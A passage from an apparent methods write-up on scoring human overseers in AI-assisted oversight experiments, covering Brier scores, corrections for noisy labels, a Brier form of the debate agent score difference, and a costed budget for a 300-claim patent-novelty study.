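A probability carries more information than a verdict because it distinguishes an overseer who is 55 per cent sure from one who is 95 per cent sure. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "novel" and 0 for "not novel". An overseer who gives the cup an 80 per cent chance of being novel scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is novel and 0.64 if it is not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Overseers get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

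With noisy labels this is no longer true. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong, an overseer who is always certain and always right scores 0.15 on average, but would get a better 0.1275 by saying 85 per cent each time. Noise therefore rewards overseers for understating their confidence. It also makes well-judged confidence look excessive. If an overseer is 95 per cent sure of a set of claims and right about 95 per cent of them, those judgments will match the labels only 81.5 per cent of the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles and a model correctly answered eight. Fixing such errors made the models' confidence look much better founded.

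*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) gives a correction. If both kinds of label error have rate *e*, the corrected score is

[(1 − *e*) × score against the label − *e* × score against the opposite label] / (1 − 2*e*).

For the 80 per cent answer, the corrected score is −0.09 if the label is "novel" and 0.77 if it is "not novel". A single corrected score means little and can be negative. But if the cup is truly novel, the average over right and wrong labels is 0.85 × (−0.09) + 0.15 × 0.77 = 0.04, the score a perfect label would give. Corrected scores vary more than ordinary ones, so they need a larger sample. They too assume that the label errors are independent of the overseer's.

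The agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth, also has a Brier version. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer it in practice because logarithms become infinite when a judge states a probability of zero. It equals twice the difference between the judge's two probabilities, so the earlier example of 0.8 for the truth and 0.6 for the falsehood gives 0.4. Independent label errors at 15 per cent would shrink this to 0.28 without changing its sign.

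### A budget for 300 claims

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare assistance with critique on 300 claims, plus 30 with planted errors. Overseers get $17.50 for each 20-minute verdict, as in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. The other rates are assumptions: $200 an hour for patent professionals, $60 an hour for research assistants, and $5 a claim for the AI.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
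|---|---|---|
| Preparing the cases | 330 claims × 30 minutes × $60 an hour | $9,900 |
| AI charts and critiques | 330 claims × $5 | $1,650 |
| Overseers | 330 claims × 2 verdicts × $17.50 | $11,550 |
| Planting and checking errors | 30 claims × 3 hours × $200 | $18,000 |
| Expert panel | 120 claims × 3 experts × 1.5 hours × $200 | $108,000 |
| Rescoring twice | 300 claims × 2 × 15 minutes × $60 an hour | $9,000 |
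| Total | | $158,100 |

The panel does not need to see every claim. If the two methods give different verdicts on a quarter of the 300 claims, the experts decide all 75 of those, which is enough to measure the difference in accuracy between the methods. To estimate overall accuracy, they also decide a random fifth of the other 225, or 45 claims, and the experimenter counts each of these as five. Undecided cases call for the same weighting, but here the experimenter sets the chance that a claim is included and does not have to guess it. Having the panel decide all 300 claims would cost $162,000 more.

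With perfect labels, a study of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of about 8 points. For the same chance of detection, the gap would have to be about 9 points if the labels came from a panel that is wrong 6 per cent of the time, and about 11 points with official labels that are wrong 15 per cent of the time.

If precision were the only goal, adding about 180 claims with official labels would be cheaper than using the panel. It would also reduce the detectable gap to 9 points, at roughly $100 a claim, or $18,000 in total. But those labels would contain the same shared errors. The additional $90,000 for the panel pays for a check on whether the winning method judges novelty better or just repeats the examiners' mistakes more often. An experimenter who cannot afford the full panel could start with the 45 randomly chosen claims, for about $40,000, and look for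 mislabelled claims on which the overseers made the same mistake as the examiner.
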